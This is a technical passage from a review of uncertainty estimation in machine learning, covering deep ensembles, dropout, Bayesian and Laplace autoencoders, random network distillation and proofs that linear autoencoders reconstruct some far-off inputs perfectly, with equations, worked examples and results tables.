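Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a method that needs no prior and no approximate posterior. They train five copies of one architecture, each from different random starting weights and on the whole training set in its own random order. Each copy outputs a distribution, given as class probabilities for classification or a mean and a variance for regression. The loss is a proper scoring rule such as negative log-likelihood (NLL), under which a network gets the best expected score by outputting the true distribution. At test time, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the five distributions. They optionally add copies of the training examples, altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which helped on some datasets.

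Every member of the ensemble trains on the same data. Neural networks have many different good solutions, so random starting weights and random data order were enough to make the members differ. The older practice, bagging, trains each member on a random resample, which contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse.

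On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, however, disagreement among five networks trained only to minimise squared error described the uncertainty less well than networks that also learned a variance did.

Ensembles and dropout can be combined. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) trained five networks with dropout, then compared the ensemble's predictions when dropout was off and when it was on in every network.

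### Turning disagreement into a score

For regression, let member $i$ output a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\mu_*$ be the average of the means. The variance of the averaged distribution splits into two parts, as Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori derive:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

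In the earlier example of the noisy instrument, three members might predict means of 6.8, 7.0 and 7.2 at $x = 5$, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric part is then 4 and the epistemic part about 0.03. At $x = 12$, where there are no readings, they might predict 3, 7 and 11, each with a variance of 0.1. The aleatoric part is 0.1 and the epistemic part about 10.7. (The variances at $x = 12$ are themselves guesses.)

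For classification the usual score is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If member $m$ outputs probabilities $p_m$ and their average is $\bar{p}$, the estimate is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

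The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew which member was right. Their difference is the part that comes from not knowing. Here it is for three pairs of members on a two-class problem:

| Probability of class A from each member | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
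| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |

The first two pairs have the same average, 0.5, so a user who saw only the ensemble's final probabilities could not tell them apart. The members of the first pair predict opposite outcomes with near certainty, while both members of the second give each outcome about an even chance.

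Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a formula for how exact Bayesian mutual information behaves when there is plenty of data. With two classes it is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves the mutual information. The denominator means that disagreement counts for more when the true answer is nearly certain. Members at 0.97 and 0.93 are as far apart as members at 0.52 and 0.48, but their mutual information is about five times as high. Jain and Bates consider this sensible, since a model that is unsure about a nearly certain outcome has more to gain from data.

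### Why random restarts work

Training the same network five times can reveal what the data leaves undetermined. The usual explanation is that a large network has many separate regions of weights where the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is low, with regions of higher loss in between. Common approximations to the posterior concentrate around one low-loss region and miss the others, while ensemble members that start with different weights tend to end in different regions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, attributes this explanation to Fort and colleagues. It would explain why deep ensembles have regularly beaten approximate Bayesian networks in benchmarks.

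Every network that dropout samples is the same trained network with some units switched off. Dropout therefore cannot sample solutions that training never visited, even though Gal and Ghahramani describe its distribution over weights as having many peaks because each unit can be on or off.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also argue that an ensemble can help if none of its members is correct, because it keeps combining them. Exact Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and concentrates on the best one as data accumulates.

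Jain and Bates study what an ensemble captures from a frequentist point of view, which uses no prior and considers how much the fitted model would vary if the data had been different. They estimate that variation with the bootstrap, retraining the model many times and randomly reweighting the training examples each time. In a two-parameter model, where they could also sample the Bayesian posterior, the two methods gave almost the same mutual information.

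A retrained neural network changes for two reasons: the reweighted data and the new random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate accordingly:

$$I_{\text{bootstrap}} = I_{\text{resampling}} + I_{\text{seeds}}$$

A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies only the seed, so it should match $I_{\text{seeds}}$. To test this, they trained one ensemble on the full data and another on each reweighted version, with ten members per ensemble and ten versions, or four of each for ImageNet. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across test inputs and the rank correlation between the ensemble's score and $I_{\text{seeds}}$.

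| Task | Resampling relative to seeds | Ensemble relative to seeds | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training randomness was the larger part on all four tasks, and the ensembles captured most of it. A rough calculation from the slopes puts the ensemble's score at nearly 80% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and a little over half on the skin lesion task, which had only 900 training images. Ensembles therefore seem to miss the most uncertainty where data is scarcest, although four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

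Bayesian theory supports this approach less strongly than the experiments do. The proof that the bootstrap gives the right answer assumes that exactly one setting of the weights is correct and that training finds the best fit. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first assumption is doubtful for neural networks. If both assumptions held, the seed would make no difference and $I_{\text{seeds}}$ would be zero. The proof covers the variation from resampling the training data, which ensembles leave out, and applies only by extension to the variation between seeds, which they measure.

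Jain and Bates suggest that using a bigger ensemble may reduce the uncertainty of predictions more than collecting more data, because averaging over many seeds cancels the variation due to the seed. Some of the epistemic uncertainty estimated from an ensemble can therefore be removed without new data.

### Dropout compared with ensembles

In the original comparison, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles did better than dropout on classification. They trained both on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Dropout gave confident predictions for some of the letters, while ensembles did so much less. The regression results were closer. Across ten datasets, the ensemble had the lower NLL on eight, but dropout had the lower typical error (root mean squared error) on eight. They attribute the ensemble's larger errors to training for NLL rather than squared error. The comparison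 also favoured dropout because its figures came from networks trained for ten times as many passes through the data.

Later experiments also mostly favour ensembles. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori compared an ensemble of five networks with 20 dropout passes on their wavy curve. Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty where training data was plentiful. The ensemble's estimate was correctly low there, but with the standard loss it also stayed rather low beyond the data, and it rose properly only with a modified loss. On photographs of facial expressions, the ensemble was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 76.7%), while dropout had the slightly lower loss. They judged ensembles the best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

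Fang and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty scores predict errors in a network that removes noise from speech. When they removed the most uncertain points from each recording's spectrogram, the error on the remaining points fell for both dropout and ensembles. Using more dropout passes or ensemble members helped, but going from 16 to 32 added little. In one recording that they examined closely, ensemble uncertainty followed the errors better, and dropout appeared to underestimate the uncertainty of wrong predictions.

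They also built an ensemble whose members predicted noise as well. Ranking points by total uncertainty came closer to a perfect ranking by error than ranking them by either part alone. The gap from a perfect ranking was 0.067 for the total, 0.094 for the epistemic part and 0.110 for the aleatoric part. Noise causes some mistakes, so a score that contains only epistemic uncertainty should not be expected to predict all of them.

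Chan and colleagues reported the largest gap between an ensemble and dropout, in reconstructing images from CT scans, which combine x-rays from many angles. A ten-member ensemble reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.95 decibels, compared with 30.25 for dropout (higher is better), but took about nine times as long to train. They attribute dropout's lower score to the noise it injects into each prediction. Gal had found that averaging 100 dropout passes slightly lowered a classifier's error on CIFAR-10, from 7.95% to 7.71%, but his baseline was the same network with dropout off, not an ensemble.

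### The units and the scale of the score

Sampling methods measure disagreement in the task model's own predictions. For a depth estimator, the standard deviation across members is in metres, and adding its square to the predicted noise variance gives a total variance that we can test directly with NLL, whereas a reconstruction error must first be converted. Sampling also improves the predictions. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five.

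An uncertainty estimate in the right units can still be the wrong size. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty in regression, re-examines the wavy-curve experiment of Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori. It finds that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rises and falls in the right places but is too small by a very large factor. Such a score can rank inputs well, but adding it to the noise variance hardly changes the total.

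The small number of members is one source of error. If predictions at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 70%, and one from 20 members by about a third. Dividing by $M$, as in the formula above, also makes the five-member estimate 20% too small on average. Mutual information estimated from $M$ members cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.6 nats for five members, while the entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9 nats. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) recommends trying several ensemble sizes, up to what the budget allows, and reporting the one with the most reliable uncertainties. The final check then requires separate data, because the chosen size will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

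Ensemble members can also be too similar. They share an architecture, a dataset and a loss, so they can make the same errors, which disagreement cannot reveal. They may also happen to agree far from the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested training members to differ but left this to future work. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares the two methods on car-bumper simulations, and its ten ensemble members still differ only in their random seeds.

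Another problem with dropout is that the user chooses how much noise to inject. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 units that each contribute 0.1. If dropout switches off 10% of the units and scales up the rest to compensate, the output has a standard deviation of 0.33. If it switches off half, the standard deviation is 1. The number of training examples can affect this spread only through the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly object that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, but a fixed dropout rate does not.

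Training can partly compensate for the choice of dropout rate. When Gal fitted atmospheric carbon dioxide readings with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two uncertainty estimates were almost indistinguishable. The position of the dropout layers also matters. In a network with a single input, a rate of 0.5 on that input makes half of the sampled functions zero everywhere. Fang and colleagues found that dropout after every layer harmed their speech network, and after trying several arrangements they kept it in only three blocks.

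Gal also warns that methods of this type underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the family of distributions they search. On solar irradiance data with missing stretches, dropout's uncertainty rose in the gaps but was still considerably too low. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same tendency and attributes it to the crude family of distributions that dropout masks can produce.

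## The case for joining error scores and sampling

Many settings of an autoencoder's weights would reconstruct the training data about equally well, so the argument for sampling applies to autoencoders as much as to task models. Several groups have trained an ensemble of autoencoders, or approximated one, and measured how much its members disagree. Another method keeps a single prediction error as the score but changes what the network predicts, so that the error matches the disagreement in an ensemble.

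### Disagreement about how likely an input is

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that if a single classifier can't be trusted on unfamiliar images, there is no reason to trust a single VAE on them either. Their Bayesian VAE therefore uses many decoders. They sample the decoder weights with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds momentum and random noise to each training step. The weights then keep moving among settings that fit well, instead of settling as they do in ordinary training. They store a copy of the decoder after every pass through the training data except the first. In one version all the decoders share an ordinary encoder, and in another each decoder has its own sampled encoder.

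With $M$ stored decoders, whose weights are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, the score for an input $x$ is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_j p(x|\theta_j)}$$

The fractions $w_m$ add up to one. If five decoders have fractions of 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19, the score is 4.99. If one decoder has 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, the score is 1.08. A low score indicates that an input is out-of-distribution, whereas most uncertainty scores are high for such inputs.

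Bayes' rule explains the formula. If $x$ were added to the training data, each stored decoder's posterior probability would change in proportion to the probability that it gives $x$. The fractions $w_m$ are these new posterior probabilities, and $D$ is roughly the number of decoders that would still have substantial probability. The model has a lot to learn from an input that would rule out most of the decoders, which fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

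The score is very sensitive to small differences between decoders, because the log-probability of an image sums contributions from hundreds of pixels. If two decoders give an image log-probabilities of −1,000 and −1,005, these differ by only half a percent, but one probability is 148 times the other, and $D$ is 1.01. The score also doesn't measure how poorly the decoders reconstruct the input. If all of them give $x$ the same tiny probability, $D$ equals $M$ and the input counts as familiar, although its reconstruction error may be very large.

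Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato tested the score on three pairs of image sets and compared it with four other scores that rely on a VAE's probabilities. The first is the log-likelihood itself. The likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a second model trained on noisy images, and the typicality test measures how far an input's log-likelihood is from the training average. WAIC trains five VAEs and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from their mean. The table gives the AUROC, with the training images named first.

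| Score | Clothing, digits | House numbers, photographs | Eight clothing classes, the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAE, shared encoder | 0.904 | 0.807 | 0.693 |
| Bayesian VAE, sampled encoders | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.683 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| Typicality test | 0.482 | 0.395 | 0.482 |
| WAIC | 0.541 | 0.293 | 0.446 |

WAIC also uses several VAEs, but it was only slightly better than guessing on the first test and worse on the other two, so having several models is not enough. WAIC still contains the unreliable likelihood itself, which the disagreement score removes by dividing each probability by the total.

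The gains are large, but the test favoured the method in two ways. The benchmark used models trained on house numbers and tested on photographs, where the plain likelihood fails. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato found that it worked decently when they swapped the two datasets. The four rival scores also didn't include reconstruction error, so the table doesn't show that sampling improves on it. Performance was modest on the hardest test, which used unfamiliar kinds of clothing. At a threshold with an 80% true-positive rate, the better version had a false-positive rate of 54% on that test, compared with 31% for photographs and 8% for digits.

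Another experiment also compared the Bayesian VAE with an ensemble of task models, but for a different purpose. Chemists search the latent space of a VAE for codes that decode to useful new molecules, and they need to know when a code is so far from the training data that it decodes to nonsense. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drew 10,000 widely scattered codes from a VAE trained on clothing. These codes had no existing labels, so the researchers decoded them, ran five classifiers on the results, and labelled the half with the highest mutual information as out-of-distribution. The decoders' disagreement predicted these labels better than two scores based on the position of the code. Decoders and classifiers thus tended to disagree on the same codes, at least for images that a VAE had generated.

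### Several reconstructions of one signal

A collection of autoencoders provides both a reconstruction error and a disagreement, and a simple identity connects them. If $M$ autoencoders reconstruct a reading $x$ as $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_M$, with mean $\bar{x}$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x-\hat{x}_m)^2 = (x-\bar{x})^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat{x}_m-\bar{x})^2$$

The average squared reconstruction error is the sum of an error that all the autoencoders share and their disagreement. If a sensor reads 1.0 and three autoencoders reconstruct it as 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, the average squared error is 0.160, nearly all of it shared. If they reconstruct it as 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the average is 0.107, all of it from disagreement. The error of a single autoencoder can't be split this way.

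In *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments*, Yong, Fathy and Brintrup measured error and disagreement on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. Each one-minute working cycle, sampled once per second, gives 1,020 readings, which their autoencoders compress to three numbers. They trained ten autoencoders on cycles with a healthy cooler. To keep the ten different, they used anchoring, which adds a penalty to each network's loss for moving away from its own randomly drawn set of weights. They used the variance of the ten reconstructions as the epistemic uncertainty. Each network also had an output for the noise variance.

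An operator of such a rig needs to tell a real change in the machine from a faulty sensor. Yong and colleagues represented real changes with cycles in which the cooler worked at 20% or 3% of its normal efficiency. They simulated faulty sensors by adding noise or a constant offset of 5 to 25% to one sensor at a time in healthy cycles.

Error and disagreement rose on average in both situations, but the disagreement reacted less to the sensor faults. As the offset grew, reconstruction error rose steeply while the disagreement rose almost linearly. In the individual cycles that Yong and colleagues examined, the autoencoders still reconstructed the normal signal when the sensor was faulty. The faulty reading was far from that reconstruction, so the error was high, but the ten networks agreed. When the cooler was near failure, the error hardly rose but the disagreement rose clearly. The sensor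 fault resembles the first numerical example above, and the failing cooler resembles the second.

The study's evidence is only suggestive. A failing cooler changes many sensors at once, whereas each simulated fault changed only one, so the difference in disagreement may partly reflect how many sensors changed. Yong and colleagues observed that healthy cycles, cooler faults and sensor faults formed separate clusters on a plot of the three scores, but they left building a classifier on the scores to future work. Oddly, adding noise to a sensor did not raise the noise output.

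### Uncertainty about the alarm itself

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, used sampled autoencoders for a different purpose. They kept reconstruction error as the evidence that something is abnormal and used sampling to estimate how reliable that verdict is. Each sampled autoencoder $m$ converts its error on a new input into an anomaly probability $p_m$, for instance the share of training inputs with a smaller error. With $\bar{p}$ as the average probability, the uncertainty of the verdict is

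$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{epistemic}} = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$$

If two autoencoders give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. If both give 0.5, the parts are 0.25 and 0. The total is 0.25 in both cases because it measures only how close the average probability is to 0.5, regardless of whether the autoencoders disagree.

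Yong and Brintrup tested the scores by excluding the detector's most uncertain cases and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy here combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of normal cases correctly left unflagged. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over including every case.

| Score for declining cases | General benchmarks | Hydraulic faults | Defects in forged parts |
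|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Aleatoric part | 4.0 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Variance of the raw errors | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The raw variance, the most obvious way to combine error scores with sampling, was nearly useless here. This may be partly because large errors tend to vary more, so the variance is high even for clear anomalies that every autoencoder correctly detects.

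A single autoencoder, which has no epistemic part, gained 4.3, 2.9 and 6.3 points, almost as much as the 4.6, 3.2 and 6.5 gained by an ensemble of ten. The ensemble had a larger advantage in accuracy. Averaged over different rates of declining, it reached 96.7% on the hydraulic faults, compared with 88.1% for the single autoencoder, although its lead on the forged parts was under one point. In these tests, sampling helped more by averaging the results of ten detectors than by showing where those results differed.

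How errors were converted into probabilities also mattered. When the probability was simply the share of training errors that were smaller, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in only 18% of runs on the general benchmarks. This rose to 83% with a rescaling that gives zero probability to any error below the training average. The published gains are probably slightly overstated, because Yong and Brintrup report the conversion that scored best for each task.

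### Uncertainty from the curvature of the loss

Training ten autoencoders takes ten times as much computation as training one. A Laplace approximation estimates their disagreement from a single trained network, using how steeply the loss rises around its weights. The training data constrains the weights tightly in directions where the loss rises steeply, but in flat directions the weights can change to give other networks that fit equally well. *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* (2022) applied this method to ordinary autoencoders, both during and after training.

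López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content*, developed a version for VAEs called SLUG, short for Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Global. Let $\mathbf{J}(x)$ be the table of numbers that records how much each output pixel would change if each weight changed slightly. The curvature of the loss is approximately

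$$\mathbf{G} = \sum_i \mathbf{J}(x_i)^\top \mathbf{H}(x_i)\,\mathbf{J}(x_i)$$

where the sum runs over the training images and $\mathbf{H}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. The steepest directions of $\mathbf{G}$ form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{U}$. The score removes these directions and measures how much the reconstruction could still change:

$$\text{SLUG}(x) = \mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathbf{J}(x)\,(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{U}\mathbf{U}^\top)\,\mathbf{J}(x)^\top\big)$$

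The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the result over all pixels. Suppose a network has two weights, and the training data fixes the first but not the second. A pixel that changes by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 0.1 per unit of the second contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the trace. A pixel that changes by 1 and 2 instead contributes $2^2 = 4$. The approximation is crude because it treats every direction as either completely fixed or completely free.

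Computing the trace pixel by pixel would take 49,152 calculations for a 128 by 128 colour image. López-Pérez and colleagues instead estimate it with 500 calculations by multiplying the outputs by random vectors and averaging the results, which gives the right answer on average. The underlying score for networks with few outputs comes from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024), which tested it on networks with up to 200 million weights. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that the score detected out-of-distribution images better than rival methods on most pairs of datasets when each method could store at most three copies of the network's weights.

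López-Pérez and colleagues tested SLUG on photographs of skin conditions. In an earlier experiment of the same design, *Are generative models fair?* compared VAEs trained on 1,668 photographs of light skin only, dark skin only, or an equal mix of both. Reconstruction error on a skin tone fell as its share of the training images rose. The encoder's standard deviation did not differ between light and dark test images, so it did not reveal the difference in error. Even with equal shares, the error was higher on dark skin. The photographs of dark and light skin showed a different mix of specific diseases, and the paper does not establish what caused the remaining gap.

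López-Pérez and colleagues report that SLUG, unlike the encoder variance, correlated strongly with reconstruction error and with underrepresentation of a skin tone. They also used a pixel-level version to pick out rulers, ink and patches in skin images. The correlation with reconstruction error is evidence that badly reconstructed images are often ones for which the training data leaves the VAE's weights undetermined. It is weaker evidence that the two scores are interchangeable, because some of the reconstruction error on dark skin remained when the training data was balanced. SLUG would be most useful if it were unaffected by that remaining error, but a correlation over all images cannot show whether it is.

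### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND) also scores an input by prediction error, but the target is a random network's output instead of the input itself. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, credit the method to Burda and colleagues, who used it to reward a program for exploring unfamiliar situations. Burda and colleagues also listed several causes of prediction error besides a lack of data.

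RND uses two networks. The target $g$ keeps its random starting weights forever. The predictor $u$ starts from other random weights and trains to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs, which needs no labels. With $K$ outputs, the score is the mean squared error

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2$$

The predictor has learned the right answers on the training inputs, so the error there is close to zero. Elsewhere, training has not forced the two functions to agree, and how much they differ at $x$ depends on how much the training inputs determine about the answer there.

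Straight lines illustrate the connection to ensembles. Suppose every network computes $a + bx$, its starting slope $b$ is random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the only training input is $x = 0$. The slope has no effect on the output at 0, so training adjusts $a$ but not $b$. The ensemble members therefore agree at $x = 0$ but keep their different slopes, and at $x = 2$ their predictions have a variance of $(2 \times 0.5)^2 = 1$.

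For RND, the predictor learns the target's value of $a$ but keeps its own slope. At $x = 2$ the error is twice the difference between two random slopes, and its average square is $4 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 2$. Half of that equals the ensemble's variance. A second training input would also fix the slope, making both the ensemble's disagreement and the RND error zero everywhere.

### Why the error matches an ensemble

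Zanger and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for infinitely wide neural networks. Their proof assumes squared loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the whole training set with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the predictor, the target and the ensemble members have the same architecture and draw their starting weights from the same distribution.

As a network gets wider, each weight has to move less during training, until the output is effectively a linear function of the weights. The effect of training then depends on a fixed function $\Theta(x,x')$, called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f_0$ the network before training. The trained network is

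$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

The labels add the same amount, $\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}Y$, to every member of an ensemble. Members differ only in the rest, $f_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}f_0(X)$, which depends on their random starting functions. For RND, the labels are the target's outputs $g(X)$. Subtracting $g(x)$ from the trained predictor gives

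$$\epsilon(x) = \big(u_0(x)-g(x)\big) - \Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\big(u_0(X)-g(X)\big)$$

This is the expression for an ensemble member with $u_0 - g$ in place of $f_0$. The predictor's starting function and the target are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. The expected squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance.

At infinite width the $K$ outputs of a network are also statistically independent, even though they share all the hidden layers. One pair of networks with $K$ outputs then provides $K$ independent errors. If $f_1, \dots, f_{K+1}$ are separately trained ensemble members and $\bar{f}$ is their mean, the theorem states that

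$$\frac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\big(f_i(x)-\bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

have the same distribution. With one output, the comparison is with an ensemble of two. The sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so the predictor and the target in effect play the parts of the two members.

The paper's statement for a single output leaves out the factor of one half, although the proof sketch divides by two. The omission would not change an AUROC, but anyone who added the score to a noise variance would get an epistemic part twice as large as it should be.

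If the theorem held exactly in practice, RND would take much less compute than an ensemble. Each extra output adds only one row of weights to the last layer, while each extra ensemble member adds a whole network. With 512 outputs, the random error in the variance estimate would be about 6%, compared with about 70% for an ensemble of five.

The proof also implies that an ensemble's variance at infinite width does not depend on the labels. If two ensembles had the same architecture and training photographs but different tasks, the members of one would disagree as much as the members of the other on any given image. The earlier objection to a separate VAE would then apply to ensembles as well. Practical networks avoid this problem because they learn features from their labels, which infinitely wide networks in this theory do not.

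### A Bayesian version and the experiments

A deep ensemble is not an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width. The kernel $\Theta$ governs training, while a different function, $\kappa$, describes how the outputs of untrained networks vary. For the posterior to be exact, the two functions would have to be the same.

Zanger and colleagues found that $\kappa$ equals the part of $\Theta$ that comes from the last layer's weights, so they built a target whose outputs have the remaining part as their covariance. Together with the predictor's random initialization, this gives the initial error a covariance of $\Theta$, and the error after training is a draw from the posterior with its mean subtracted. Adding one output's error to an estimate of the mean prediction gives one posterior sample, so a network with $K$ outputs can supply $K$ samples.

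An experiment tested the theory on artificial data with three input dimensions, 10 training points and 5,000 test points. It compared the variance across 512 separately trained small networks with the errors of a single RND model with 512 outputs, at increasing network widths. The discrepancy shrank sharply as the networks got wider, for both standard RND and the Bayesian version, and the trend was visible at widths that people use in practice.

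This experiment confirms the mathematics in a setting chosen to resemble the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't show how well RND matches an ensemble of image classifiers, which learn features and train on small batches with finite steps. Zanger and colleagues consider the behaviour of such networks an open question. The theorem also doesn't establish that ensemble variance is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and RND would reproduce any weaknesses of ensembles as well as their strengths.

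### The autoencoder's target is the input

Reconstruction error resembles RND with the random target replaced by the input. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so it doesn't show that a single autoencoder would measure ensemble disagreement. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions, not a result in the paper, but the straight-line example shows where the proof fails.

Suppose a straight line has to reproduce its input and again trains only at $x = 0$. It learns to output 0 there and keeps its random slope. At $x = 2$ its output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the correct output is 2. The average squared error is $1 + 2^2 = 5$, while the ensemble variance is still 1. In general, averaging over random starting weights gives

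$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\hat{x})^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}) + \big(x-\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}]\big)^2$$

These are the disagreement and the shared error from the hydraulic study, now averaged over every possible starting point. With RND, the target is a random function like the predictor, so the shared error is also random and on average equals the variance. An autoencoder's target is its input, which is not such a function. Its shared error can be zero or far larger than the disagreement, and no constant factor converts one into the other.

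An autoencoder departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways too. The theorem requires every layer to be infinitely wide, but an autoencoder's code may consist of only 32 numbers. A VAE also adds noise to the code and trains with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on top of the squared error. Even the disagreement among VAEs may therefore differ from what the theory predicts.

The extra term, the error that all the networks share, can include epistemic uncertainty that their disagreement misses. If no training face wore sunglasses, ten autoencoders might all reconstruct a dark lens as bright skin. They would disagree little, although training on photographs of people in sunglasses would correct the mistake. But shared error can also come from a code too small to represent fine texture. All ten autoencoders will then blur the texture in the same way, and more data will not help. Measuring the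 shared error does not show which of these two causes produced it.

A second autoencoder, trained from different random weights, is enough to separate the shared part of the error from the disagreement. Half the squared difference between the two reconstructions estimates the disagreement. Subtracting that from the average of the two squared errors leaves the product of the two errors, which estimates the shared part. If the errors at a pixel are 0.4 and 0.5, the average squared error is 0.205, the disagreement is 0.005 and the shared part is 0.20. The estimate from one pixel is very noisy, so it should be averaged over the whole image. Capsa offers another combination, a VAE with dropout, which also requires repeated passes.

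## Does reconstruction error rise on unfamiliar inputs?

The argument for reconstruction error depends on an autoencoder reconstructing unfamiliar inputs badly, which Kent considered reasonable but did not prove. This assumption is false for linear autoencoders, the simplest kind. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Their proof builds on a 1988 result by Bourlard and Kamp.

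### The proof for linear autoencoders

The proof begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the $d$ directions along which the data vary most. These directions are the columns of the matrix $V_d$. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so $V_d^\top V_d = I$. PCA subtracts the average of the training data from an input, giving a row vector $x$, and encodes it as $xV_d$. It decodes by multiplying by $V_d^\top$, so the reconstruction of $x$ is $xV_dV_d^\top$.

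Now take any input that is a combination of the kept directions, $a = cV_d^\top$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Its reconstruction is

$$aV_dV_d^\top = cV_d^\top V_dV_d^\top = cV_d^\top = a$$

The error is zero no matter how large the numbers in $c$ are. Inputs of this form make up a flat surface through the centre of the data, called a subspace.

Bouman and Heskes construct an input $a$ that has no reconstruction error but is far from all the training data. They project the data onto the subspace, start at the edge of the projected data, and move outward within the subspace. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from any training point to $a$ is the squared distance from that point to the subspace plus the squared distance from its projection to $a$. The second part grows without limit as $a$ moves outward, so for any distance $\delta$, some input with no reconstruction error lies farther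 than $\delta$ from every training point.

A linear autoencoder consists of an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix. At the best possible fit, the encoder matrix is $V_dC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder matrix is $C^{-1}V_d^\top$. Their product is $V_dV_d^\top$, which projects inputs onto the same subspace as PCA. More data of the same kind would locate this subspace more precisely, but it would still extend to infinity.

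### Two points ranked in opposite orders

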